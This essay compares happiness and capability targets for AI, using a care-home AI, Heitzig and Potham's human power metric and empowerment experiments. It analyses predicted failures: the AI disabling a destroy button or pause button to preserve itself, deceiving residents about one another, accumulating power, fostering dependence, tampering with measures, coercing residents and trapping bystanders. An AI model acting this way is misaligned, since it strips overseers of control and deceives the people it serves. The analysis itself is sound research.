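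Heitzig and Potham's AI stops adding options at some point, and sooner for someone who is more easily confused, whereas an AI that maximized empowerment would keep adding them. But 19 options is a strange recommendation, since Ruth would get the wrong dinner nearly half the time. The symmetry that favours setting ζ to 2 does not justify so many wrong dinners. To make the AI offer five options, the owners would have to raise ζ to about 4.8.

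The result about confirmation is more reassuring. Suppose Ruth orders the AI to do either A or B, and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If the AI obeys at once, she gets what she wanted 90% of the time. If it asks her to confirm and starts again whenever her two answers differ, a mistake gets through only when she makes it twice in a row. With γ at 0.99, her capability rises from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would outweigh the benefit of catching the few remaining mistakes, so the AI asks once and then obeys.

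Heitzig and Potham also prove that the AI can benefit from committing to a plan that people know about. If the minibus always leaves for the market at ten on Thursdays, Ruth can plan around it and achieve more of her possible goals. The proof assumes that she is perfectly rational and that the AI fully maximizes its objective. Their analysis also predicts some unwelcome behavior, such as misleading people about one another and disabling a button that would destroy the AI.

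In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) used an earlier version of the metric to train a simulated robot. The robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that she couldn't open. The robot didn't know which square she wanted, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how she would behave for each goal, and then learned how to act itself. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

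The robot worked out this sequence without any reward for keys or doors, which is encouraging. But an AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would probably have opened the door too, so the simulation doesn't show that the new metric is better. The simulation also had only one person, so it couldn't test whether the metric protects the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for experiments in large environments with real people.

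### How close this comes to Sen

Heitzig and Potham say that Sen's approach inspired their metric, and it gets several of his cases right. A wheelchair adds to Ruth's power because it brings new goals within her reach, while a bicycle adds nothing. A fasting woman has more power than a starving one. The metric also accounts for people who don't realize what is open to them. If Ruth would never ask for the minibus because she thinks it is for other people, her chance of reaching the seaside is low, so the AI has a reason to tell her she can use the minibus.

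The AI also gains nothing merely by talking Ruth out of wanting a flat, because the flat stays on the list of possible goals. The AI has no beliefs about which goal she holds, so getting better at predicting her wishes gives it no reason to remove her other options, whereas under Kreps's average over possible tastes it would.

But Sen cares about the lives people have reason to value, and the metric counts any goal in the set. When Ruth is certain to achieve any goal she picks, her power is the logarithm of the number of goals, so the metric ranks her options exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's "naive principle" does. If each bingo room is a separate goal, bingo in any of four rooms gives her 2 bits, while a choice between the library, the garden and lunch with her sister gives her 1.6. The metric also gives the same score to someone who may only walk home and someone who may only hop, which is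 the comparison that led Sen to reject counting.

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out value judgements. They argue that people's goals change, that nobody can reliably infer them from behavior, and that predictions of them will always be uncertain. An AI would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people if it promoted what they value or followed London and Heidari's version of the capability approach. That version also requires a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to draw up. A metric based on which states people can reach is less demanding for the AI and doesn't require data about any individual's goals.

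This is a good reason not to let an AI decide which lives are worth living. It is a weaker reason for the owners to avoid that judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether four bingo rooms are one goal or four. Heitzig and Potham recognize that goals with many variations can distort the score, and they describe an alternative that counts every possible state of the world as a goal. But the score then depends on how finely the AI's model describes the world. If the model records which bingo room Ruth is in, extra bingo rooms will raise the score.

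They also suggest a compromise in which the AI learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. That would bring the metric closer to Sen's approach, but the AI could again raise its score by changing what Ruth wants or by removing options it expects her not to use. The owners could again take the weights from residents of other homes. If the four bingo rooms shared the weight of one ordinary goal, they would give Ruth 0 bits, and the other three options would still give her 1.6 bits. The owners would then be making the kind of value judgement that Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid.

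## How capability targets go wrong

An AI that scores people's options has no reason to force the drip on Ruth, but it can still reach a degenerate optimum by any of the four routes. It can provide worthless options, tamper with the record of what people can do, alter people so that they score higher, or change who is counted. It can also stop people from using up their options, which an AI that scores happiness has much less reason to do. Some of these failures follow from caring about capabilities at all. Others come from a crude measure, which the owners could replace, or from the instruction to maximize, which they could drop.

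### Twenty new activities

Suppose the care home offers 20 activities a week, and the owners tell the AI to increase that number. A month later the timetable lists 40.

| What the AI added | Number |
|---|---|
| Second sessions, at the same hour, of activities that already had room for everyone | 8 |
| Sessions at five in the morning | 5 |
| Classes in a basement that residents can't get into | 4 |
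| Classes that appear only on the staff computer | 3 |

The count has doubled, but nobody's week is any better. Residents go to the same choir and the same bingo as before.

A better measure would not count most of the new activities. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open four doors for a person. One door is too small for her and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more influence than opening two. For the same reason, the duplicate sessions and the basement classes would add nothing. The human power metric would also exclude classes that residents have never heard of.

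The five o'clock sessions are harder to reject because they are real and distinct options. The AI can discount them only if it knows that almost nobody wants them, and the owners can give it that information through the weights. All 20 additions therefore result from crude counting rather than from caring about capabilities.

Counting options better would not help Ruth if she had every option on the list and was still miserable. Suppose the minibus has its lift, the library delivers and her sister visits every Tuesday, but Ruth answers 2 every evening. The AI still gets full marks, because its target measures what she can do and not how she feels. This failure does come from making capabilities the target.

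The best reply is that misery often reduces what a person can do. Someone too depressed to get dressed can't go to the market, even if transport is available. The human power metric can reflect this, so the AI has a reason to find her a doctor. But Ruth may be able to go to the market and still come home as unhappy as she left. Since Sen counts being happy as a functioning, the owners could add the ability to be happy to the list. They would then find it hard to judge whether Ruth has that ability without asking how happy she is.

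### Options that leave no evidence

Faking the options residents have can be easier for an AI than faking a happiness score, which requires changing the answers residents give every evening. If the AI advertises a weekly trip to the theatre and nobody asks to go, the records look the same whether or not it could have provided a minibus.

An AI that calculates people's options from its own predictions may overstate them without falsifying any record. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. If the AI's model wrongly assumes that Ruth can use the booking website, the AI will count dozens of outings as available to her. The score doesn't include anything she reports about her evenings, so saying she is unhappy about being stuck indoors won't correct the mistake.

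Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment by a person's influence on what she senses. This measure has a stranger weakness, which Jacob Cannell describes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay arguing that a safe AI could empower people instead of learning their values in detail. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the user types would score close to the maximum. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror also scores highly. A wall of lights that responded to Ruth's every gesture might therefore count for more than a trip to town. Cannell proposes measuring a person's influence on the state of the world instead.

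These are failures of measurement, and the owners can reduce them with random checks of the options the AI advertises. Such checks work well for theatre trips but less well for options that people rarely use or can use only once. For example, the owners can't move Ruth out every month to check whether she could leave for good.

### Making people better at choosing

An AI that scores capabilities might prefer to give people a stimulant rather than the sedative that could raise a hedonic AI's score. Heitzig and Potham point out that their AI has an incentive to bring about situations in which people are more rational, if people's rationality varies by situation.

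Suppose Ruth can choose between eight outings and gets the one she wants 90% of the time. Ignoring delays and with the reliability preference set to 2, she has log₂(8 × 0.9²) = 2.7 bits of power. A drug that raised her accuracy to 99% would give her almost 3 bits. Without the drug, the AI would have to offer nearly ten outings to achieve the same gain. The drug costs less than two more outings, and the score doesn't include the sleep she loses by taking it. The AI would also have a reason to stop her Sunday sherry if drinking it lowered her accuracy.

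Cannell accepts that an AI with his target might eventually alter people's minds, once their minds had become the main limit on their power. He expects such changes to be in their long-term interest, because power helps with almost any goal. A commenter on the essay asked how the formula would distinguish between an AI that gives somebody resources and one that brainwashes her into wanting more power, if both leave her with more power. Cannell replied that a very capable AI would find it easier to produce the wealth itself. That answer gives people no protection if brainwashing turns out to be easier.

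This failure comes from maximizing. Helping people think clearly is usually good for them, and most residents would welcome a hearing aid or a quieter room to make decisions in. The owners could allow the AI to give such help when a resident asks for it, but not to use anything that alters her mind.

### Fewer people to serve

An AI that maximizes the average number of options per resident has a reason to move out anyone confined to bed. Average happiness has the same problem, and a fixed list of names solves it in both cases.

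The human power metric has a less obvious version of the problem. It adds a term for each person and treats a larger sum as worse, so any additional person lowers the score. With 100 residents who have 3 bits each and the inequality setting at 1, the score is −3.64. If ten of them leave and the AI stops counting them, the score rises to −3.49, although nobody has gained an option. A newborn child lowers the score however good her prospects are. Heitzig and Potham required that adding a person with unlimited power should change nothing, so adding anyone with less power makes the score worse.

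The owners could keep residents on the list after they die and count them as having 0 bits. This would give the AI a strong reason to keep people alive, but an even stronger reason to prevent births, since everyone who is born eventually dies and adds another 0 to the list. Cannell, using a different measure, also says that an AI built to empower a few specific people "may seek to end reproduction", though he thinks this is less of a danger if the AI serves humanity in general.

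Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about who counts will arise on a large scale, as they do in welfare theory. These questions arise whenever an AI maximizes a combined score over a population it can change, so they don't show that capabilities are a worse target than happiness.

### Guarding options from the people who have them

An AI assistant that protects a person's options can stop her from doing what she wants, as Du and colleagues saw in a simple video game. Players steered a spacecraft towards a landing site, and an AI copilot that didn't know where the site was could override them. The researchers rewarded the copilot for successful landings and added a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. With a small bonus, 20 players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without one. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and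 keep the craft hovering, since a landed craft can no longer go anywhere else.

Cannell describes a similar failure in an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues. An assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked another agent from entering a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have had fewer choices, even though a large reward was at the far end. An assistant that looked further ahead moved out of the way.

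Looking further ahead doesn't always help, because some good choices permanently close off other options. Suppose the AI also advises Anna, a 32-year-old carer who is thinking of having a child and expects to live another 55 years. It scores her options at 10 points a year if she has no child. If she has one, the score falls to 8 points a year for 18 years, because she will be less free to travel or change jobs, then rises to 12 points a year, because a grown child and perhaps grandchildren will open up other things to do. A discount rate of 5% means that each year counts for 5% less than the one before.

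| Discount rate | Total without a child | Total with a child | What the AI favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 425 | 443 | Having the child |
| 5% a year | 188 | 177 | Remaining childless |

The verdict changes at a discount rate of about 2.7%. Whoever set the rate was probably not thinking about Anna's family. Neither total depends on whether Anna wants a child.

When a choice involves risk, a patient AI is more restrictive than an impatient one. Suppose Tom has 5 bits of power a day, expects to live another ten years, and wants to swim in the sea, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning. Unlocking the beach gate gives him one extra bit that day. Without discounting, the risk of drowning reduces his expected total by about 18 bits, so the AI keeps the gate locked. It would unlock the gate only if it discounted the future by more than about 0.5% a day, so that a day a year from now counted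 for about 16% as much as today. At that rate it would certainly advise Anna against having a child. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to reason similarly about anything people could use to hurt themselves, and to provide it only if it thinks they most probably won't hurt themselves with it.

The discount rate makes no difference for a vow. A man considering entering a monastery can already live as a monk and leave whenever he likes. After a binding vow, he can only live as a monk. A score that never falls when options are added can't favour the vow, because he already had every option the vow leaves him. He may want to be bound, which requires giving up his other options.

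Critics of Cannell's essay raised the same worry about money, arguing that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long-term focus favours saving, and suggested matching the AI's discount rate to people's own or using learned human values for the short term. Matching the rates would help with spending such as an expensive dinner, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the vow.

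The best defence of the capability target is that a capability set exists for a person to choose a life from. The failure comes from telling a system to maximize her remaining options at every later moment. If the owners instead scored the lives open to Anna today, a life with a child would count, and she could choose it without lowering the score. But the AI would then have no reason to protect the options she will need next year. The owners could instead deduct points only for options she loses without her consent, but the AI would then gain by talking her into giving up the ones that take the most resources to maintain.

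An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective would be less obstructive than one that hovers over the landing site. If it never carried out irreversible orders, people would have no power to achieve what they ordered, so it has a reason to ask for confirmation, delay and eventually obey. This is sensible if Ruth wants to sell her house, but for a woman of 42 who wants a child, a delay of a few years may amount to a refusal.

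### Outings that nobody may refuse

Since the owners can't easily see who is able to go out, they may score the AI on how many residents actually do. Suppose 60 of the 100 residents can go out on Thursdays and 35 usually do. To raise the score, the AI can buy a lift for the minibus, or it can lock those 60 people out of their bedrooms until lunchtime and put them on the bus.

| What the AI does | Residents who can go out | Residents who do | Residents who can stay in |
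|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 35 | 100 |
| Buys the lift | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Locks the bedrooms | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Locking the bedrooms earns the AI a higher score. The AI has made going out compulsory without making any more residents able to go out. It could do the same with medical checks, exercise classes and visits from relatives.

London and Heidari would call this unjustified paternalism, which they define as replacing a person's options with ones that somebody else regards as best for her, without meeting the strict conditions for overriding her choice. When those options concern her body, health or relationships, replacing them violates her basic capabilities. They add that people may go along with such treatment because they depend on whoever imposes it. For example, a resident may board the bus without protest because whoever is sending her also controls the heating.

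This failure comes from a crude measure, and a defender of capability targets can fairly say that an AI which locks the bedrooms is no longer promoting capabilities. The owners could pair each option with its opposite, so that being able to stay in counts as much as being able to go out. They could also treat full attendance as a warning sign, since 60 people rarely all want to do the same thing on the same Thursday. But they would still have to find out who is free to refuse, and asking residents works only if they aren't afraid of what will happen when they answer.

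Scoring what people do is sometimes the right policy. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to decide whether to eat, so the owners should care whether she has eaten and not only whether lunch was available. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define that flourishing. An AI that scored everyone's achievements would in effect answer both questions by treating every resident as unable to decide for herself.

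### Helping one person and trapping another

An AI can give the person it serves more options by reducing someone else's. In November 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced a set of simulated environments to measure how often this happens. Each is a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and whenever either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls get in the way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

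The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The researchers then estimated how much the bystander's actions influenced where she would be three moves later, and counted her as disempowered if she had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability.

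| What the assistant can do | Disempowers when maximizing the user's empowerment | Disempowers when serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The most alarming figure is therefore evidence against serving a person's inferred goal, not against maximizing her options. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop them. The empowerment maximizer assumes the bystander will move at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has less reason to freeze her. In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives is small enough to be due to chance.

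The harm took several forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user came that way. A third left a bystander trapped in the corner where she had started, because the user never needed to go there. This assistant did nothing to her, but she counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her. The percentages depend on this baseline, so they don't measure how often real assistants would leave bystanders worse off than they would be with no assistant.

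As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 110 further layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more of her goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The researchers weighted both people equally and note that nobody knows the correct weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

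This failure comes from maximizing for one person without counting the others, and a happiness target could cause it too. An AI told to improve only Ruth's mood might give her the best table every evening, so that Tom never gets it. Counting everyone is the best reply, but there is still only one best table, and the AI will still have to take some options from one resident to give them to another.

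### An AI that protects its own position

Although Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone, their own analysis finds that it would reward behavior most people would not want from an AI.

The clearest case concerns switching the AI off. In one model, a person can have a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it. Each button raises her power by giving her another choice. But she has less power whenever the AI isn't there to help, and after destruction the loss is permanent. Under most conditions, an AI that fully maximizes the objective provably disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to use either button too often or considers its own help too valuable.

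In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI tolerates a pause button only if the chance that she will use it is below about one in eleven. The proof appears to use a more lenient formula than the objective's own, which would put the limit at about one in a thousand with its inequality settings at 1. Under either formula, the more useful the AI thinks it is, the lower the chance of a pause it will accept.

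Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as the metric measures it, so they aren't clearly undesirable. But people most need the button when the AI is wrong about its own effect on them, and an AI that wrongly believes it adds ten bits will disable the button for the same reason as one that is right. The incentive comes from maximizing, since an AI that maximized happiness would also lose points when somebody switched it off. The owners shouldn't let either score decide whether the button works, and they could put it on a circuit that the AI doesn't control.

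The AI may also deceive people about one another. Suppose the shared garden survives only if most residents water it, and each will water it only if she thinks the others will. In fact, hardly anyone would bother. If the AI tells everyone that the others have promised to help, the garden flourishes and all of them have somewhere to go. Heitzig and Potham expect this incentive when true beliefs would lead people to a result that is worse for all of them, though they haven't analyzed it formally. They suggest subtracting points when people's beliefs about others differ from how those others behave. This would discourage lying, but the AI would still lie if the gain were large enough. The underlying problem is that the measure counts what people can reach but not whether they understand their situation. A rule against deceiving residents would be simpler, and in this case the AI could organize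 a rota instead.

Finally, the AI may gain power faster than the people it serves, and the score would not show this because it measures only people's power. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the AI can understand. Suppose each finding adds 0.1 bits to each person's power and 1 bit to the AI's. After 20 findings, each person can reach four times as many goals as before, and the AI can reach about a million times as many as it could before.

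Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether an AI accumulating power is a problem if people's power also grows. It might not be if the AI were certain to keep the same objective. But people's new options would increasingly depend on a system they could no longer restrain, and a fault in its objective would matter more as that dependence grew. Accumulating power is also useful to an AI that maximizes happiness, so the problem again comes from maximizing rather than from valuing capabilities.

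### Depending on the AI

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power includes whatever people can achieve with the AI's help. An AI that books every taxi and speaks to every doctor for Ruth can therefore score very well, even if she has forgotten how to do either herself. When the AI breaks down, she will have fewer options than she had before it arrived.

Their remedy is to make the AI assume a small chance of failure at each step. Suppose it can either do everything for Ruth, which gives her 3 bits while it is running and 0 after it fails, or teach her to manage, which gives her 2 bits either way. If it considers a single future day, with the settings for inequality and uncertainty at 1, it will teach her only if the assumed chance of failure that day is above one in seven. At 1%, it would still make her dependent. The owners would therefore have to choose the assumed rate based on how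 much independence they want for her, and that rate might be much higher than the real one.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and start minimizing people's power. The AI would then have a reason not to take control of every door and bank account, because a corrupted version would inherit that control. This partly addresses the problem of an AI that outgrows the people it serves, but the AI still has to predict what a corrupted version could do, and it may predict wrongly.

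Dependence isn't always bad. Ruth depends on her wheelchair, and nobody thinks she should practise doing without it. The objection is to dependence that she didn't choose or that leaves her helpless when something fails. A measure that accounts for breakdowns can capture much of that. The owners could also make the assumption true by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, with staff on hand for emergencies, and recording who still gets to the doctor, the market and a sister's house.

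## Targets that combine happiness and capabilities

A capability score doesn't show that a resident with every option is miserable. The owners of the care home could therefore add a happiness score and keep the capability score, which would fall if a resident could no longer leave her room, even if she remained content. The several ways of combining the two scores can lead to very different treatment of the same person.

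### Four rules for one anxious resident

Edith is anxious most afternoons and usually rates her happiness 3 out of 10 in the evening. She walks well, has friends downstairs and makes her own decisions, so she scores 8 out of 10 for capability. The AI could leave things as they are, or move her to a quiet room upstairs, further from the garden and her friends. It could also ask the doctor for a sedative. A light dose would make her drowsy after lunch, and a heavy one would keep her dozing for most of the day.

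| Plan | Evening answer | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 3 | 8 |
| Quiet room upstairs | 6 | 7 |
| Light sedative | 7 | 5 |
| Heavy sedative | 9 | 2 |

The doctor has explained both doses to Edith. After a lifetime of anxiety she would choose the heavy one, and nobody has pressed her to. What the AI does depends on which rule the owners have given it:

| Rule | What the AI does | Its choice for Edith |
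|---|---|---|
| Weighted list | Averages the evening answer and the capability score, and picks the highest result | Quiet room |
| Capability minimum | Rules out plans that score below 5 for capability, then picks the highest evening answer | Light sedative |
| Misery alarm | Picks the highest capability score, but calls a nurse if the evening answers average below 4 for two weeks | Leaves things as they are, then calls the nurse |
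| Authentic happiness | Picks the highest evening answer, ignoring answers that rest on false beliefs or manipulation | Heavy sedative |

An AI with a purely hedonic target would choose the heavy sedative even if Edith had refused it. If its target were purely capabilities, it would leave her anxious and call nobody.

### Happiness as one item on the list

The weighted list follows Sen in treating happiness as one functioning among several. It stops the AI from ignoring a resident who can do everything and enjoys none of it. But if happiness has enough weight, it can compensate for the loss of almost anything else. If happiness counts for less than 25% of the score, the AI leaves Edith as she is. It chooses the quiet room between 25% and about 63% and the heavy sedative above that, and it never chooses the light sedative.

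The owners can make lopsided plans less attractive by multiplying the two scores, as the HDI does with its components, instead of adding them. With equal weights, the quiet room then scores √(6 × 7) = 6.5 and the heavy sedative √(9 × 2) = 4.2. The heavy sedative would win only if happiness counted for more than about 78%. This helps, but somebody still has to choose the weight. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main challenges of designing AI for well-being, because optimizing creates trade-offs between goals that are difficult to measure.

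The weighted list also leaves the AI with a reason to tamper with Edith's answers. Coaching her to answer 9 instead of 3 adds three points to her average without changing her life, and no honest plan in the table adds more than one point.

### Living exactly at the minimum

A capability minimum rules out some options entirely. The drip leaves Ruth unable to see friends or make decisions, so the AI can't use it, however happy it makes her. The minimum would permit a drug that made her blissful and left her as alert and free as before, but the case against such a drug is much weaker, at least if she can stop taking it whenever she likes.

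However, a minimum capability score gives the AI no reason to leave anyone above it. This is why the light sedative scores exactly 5. The doctor can prescribe any dose, and if each extra milligram makes Edith slightly happier and slightly less capable, the AI will ask for more until her capability score falls to 5. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the ignored goods fell to 4 when that was the lowest level allowed.

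Capabilities that make people happier can stay well above the minimum, as friendship often will. Capabilities fall to the minimum when they compete with happiness or cost money that could buy more happiness elsewhere. A minimum that the owners meant to protect the worst off can therefore become the normal standard for everyone.

Small measurement errors then matter a great deal. Suppose the capability assessment is typically off by half a point in either direction. If the minimum is 5 and all 100 residents score exactly 5, about 50 of them are actually below it. Raising the required score to 6 would cut that to about two, provided the AI can't influence the errors. A resident at the minimum also has no reserve, so a bout of flu takes her below it. The owners could require the AI to keep her above the minimum on 19 days out of 20, counting the days when she is ill.

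Before choosing a minimum, the owners should imagine every resident living exactly at it for years, because the rule allows that. If they would be ashamed of such a home, the minimum is too low. They could also forbid the AI to lower anyone's capability score below its present level without her agreement, which would protect Edith's score of 8 as well as the general minimum of 5. Like London and Heidari's condition about life plans, this would let one resident block a change that helps thirty others.

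A minimum can also override people who know what they want. Edith understands the heavy dose and would choose it, but the rule forbids it. A defender of capabilities could reply that the rule wrongly counts the dose as a loss of capabilities. If the drug wears off overnight and someone asks her each morning whether she wants it, she wakes with her options intact and gives them up for the day, much as a person who fasts gives up breakfast. This is a good reply if Edith can really refuse in the morning, but it fails if the drug makes her dependent or if she is never fully awake when the nurse asks.

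### Misery as an alarm

The misery alarm's main advantage is that it uses happiness as information without rewarding the AI for raising it. Edith's happiness score of 3 remains good evidence that something is wrong because the AI hasn't been trying to turn it into a 9. The capability score covers the opposite case, in which someone is content because she has stopped expecting anything.

The advantage disappears if an alarm leaves the AI worse off in any way. If the nurse's visit comes out of the AI's budget, for example, the AI has a reason to coach Edith to raise her answer to 4, or to ask for just enough sedative to keep it there. To prevent this, the owners would have to pay for visits from a separate budget and have someone other than the AI collect the answers.

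The alarm also does nothing for a resident who answers 4.5 every evening for ten years. If the owners set it higher, it will go off for every bereavement, and staff may learn to ignore it. The AI may also still protect options even when this harms people who want to use them, as it did when it kept the beach gate locked for Tom.

The rule also leaves the nurse, the doctor and Edith to decide whether she should have the sedative. That is sensible in a care home with nurses, but an AI that allocates health spending for a whole country could trigger a million alarms at once, and it would need another rule to decide which ones people look at first.

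### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) agrees with hedonists that nothing can make a person's life go better or worse unless it affects her experience, but he denies that welfare is only a state of mind. He tentatively suggests that you enjoy a game of tennis only if you are really playing, not if you are floating in a tank and only seem to be playing.

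In a 1996 book, Sumner added two conditions for a person's happiness to count as welfare. First, it must not rest on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her. She is well enough informed when no further fact would change how she rates her life. Second, her happiness must not be the product of something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) sets out and criticizes these conditions.

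This rule prevents much of what goes wrong with a hedonic target. If the AI replaces Ruth's sister with a program and Ruth would be horrified to find out, her enjoyment doesn't count. Neither does contentment that the AI has produced by wearing down her hopes of a flat. The owners could check by having an outside visitor tell ten residents a month what the AI has been doing for them and then ask for their ratings again. A large drop would suggest that the earlier ratings depended on the residents not knowing what the AI had been doing.

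It doesn't block the heavy sedative, because Edith knows what she is choosing. But Sumner distinguishes pleasure, a sensation, from enjoyment, a response to one's situation as a whole, and he thinks that enjoyment is what matters. If Edith gives a 9 only because she feels warm and drowsy, her score is weaker evidence of welfare than a 9 that reflects her view of her life, so the owners would have to ask her about more than her mood. If she still endorses a life spent mostly dozing, Sumner's rule accepts her verdict. A defender of capabilities would call that a failure of the rule, and Sumner would disagree.

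The information condition causes a problem when it is applied to suffering. Petersen imagines a man who points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. On Petersen's reading, Sumner must say that you had no negative welfare while the man was counting. Now suppose Edith is anxious because she wrongly believes that strangers come into her room at night. An AI that applied the condition to fear as well as happiness would have no reason to comfort her. It could also invent an intruder to keep other residents indoors without lowering its score. The owners should therefore apply the conditions only to happiness and count all suffering in full.

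Sumner's conditions also don't apply to beings who can't be informed or autonomous, such as young children and animals. Their welfare depends only on enjoyment and suffering. This is humane for residents with advanced dementia, whose comfort should count even though they can't assess their lives. But it gives the AI a reason to sedate a resident so heavily that the conditions no longer apply to her, because her contentment would then count in full, whereas it would count for nothing if she were only lightly sedated and had been deceived. The owners could remove this incentive by judging each resident by the abilities she had before the AI intervened.

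Two other difficulties are harder to fix. When someone discovers that she was deceived, Sumner lets her decide whether that period of her life went well. Petersen objects that it is unclear which of her later assessments has authority. The same person may call those years a farce in May and a happy time in August. An AI can influence her assessment by choosing when she learns the truth and who tells her.

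The other difficulty concerns people's standards. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that Sumner's autonomy condition can't correct the poor evaluative attitudes it is meant to correct. For instance, Edith might believe she isn't worth an hour of a carer's time, even though nobody taught her to think so and she has all the relevant facts. Her satisfaction with being left alone would seem to pass both of Sumner's conditions. A capability minimum would at least guarantee her the hour if she wanted it.

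### Two proposals from 2026

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional well-being mode that would combine several of these elements. They set out three principles. Developers should change the objective to reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They should let the user choose the assistant's role, which could be a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with her, or a coach who challenges her. And they should avoid paternalism by having the assistant explain any pushback briefly and letting the user overrule it.

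Volunteers would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could also use existing questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a short measure of several dimensions of flourishing. This target is mostly reported happiness over a longer period, with the user's own goals added. It includes little about what she is able to do, although Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant watch for signs that she depends on it for ordinary decisions.

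They illustrate the need for such measures with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep her from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would show this. The most direct remedy is to compare whole conversations by how people later feel about them, but collecting those judgments takes time and money.

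A method that takes fewer resources is to train a second model to predict the user's eventual verdict, and to use its predictions to reward the assistant along the way. Suppose the model predicts a final rating of 5 when a conversation starts and 8 after a flattering reply, but the user eventually gives a 4. Under potential-based shaping, ignoring any discount for delay, the assistant gains 3 points when the prediction rises. At the end it receives the real rating of 4 and loses the predicted 8. Its total is 3 + 4 − 8 = −1, which is the real rating minus the original prediction, so it gained nothing by inflating the prediction. This works only if the user answers the follow-up. As Anderson and colleagues note, it also can't help developers who ask about the wrong outcome.

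They answer four objections:

- Some people think that training on immediate preferences is the right default because it produces assistants that most users like. Anderson and colleagues would keep that default and add the new mode as an option.
- Follow-ups may be unreliable and intrusive. They agree that measurement is difficult and want to collect as little data as possible from volunteers, but point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.
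- A system that promotes well-being may impose its makers' values. They rely on users' freedom to choose a role, overrule the assistant and leave the mode, while admitting that defaults and labels can still steer people.
- Better product design might be enough without new training. They reply that a coaching button on a model trained to please will keep conflicting with what the model has learned.

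The last reply is persuasive. The first is sound but limited. If a chatbot has convinced someone that he is a prophet, he is unlikely to turn on a mode that would challenge him. An optional mode may mostly attract people who already welcome criticism.

*Positive Alignment* goes further towards capabilities. Laukkonen and colleagues reject any single reward for flourishing. They would track mood and loneliness over time, but also autonomy, resilience and mastery of skills. One of their measures is whether the assistant helps someone finish a task while building the skills she will need to do it alone. An assistant that did everything for her would score badly on this measure even if she loved using it.

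Because long studies are slow, one proposal is to look for early signs, such as an immediate change in how autonomous, competent or connected to others a person feels. These signs are still feelings, so an assistant could raise them by flattery. The proposed test of whether the person can later do the task without help would be much harder to fake.

Laukkonen and colleagues leave the choice of target to users, who could also choose an assistant that only follows instructions. Communities could adapt shared models to their own values, and many bodies could oversee the models instead of one company or government. This avoids imposing one idea of the good life on everyone. But Edith's assistant still has to weigh happiness against capabilities when a plan improves her mood and weakens her skills. She could set the weights herself, but then the assistant shouldn't advise her on them.

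Both papers argue for a direction of research, and neither reports a trial of the system it proposes. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a related case for using measures from the social sciences to track how AI changes its users over time, and for using the results in alignment. They hope to detect harmful patterns while people are still using a system. This is difficult because, as van der Maden and colleagues point out, well-being changes slowly while AI systems optimize quickly. If a company updates its assistant every month and asks users about their lives after three months, each answer reflects several versions of the assistant.

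### Does the choice of target matter less than the safeguards?

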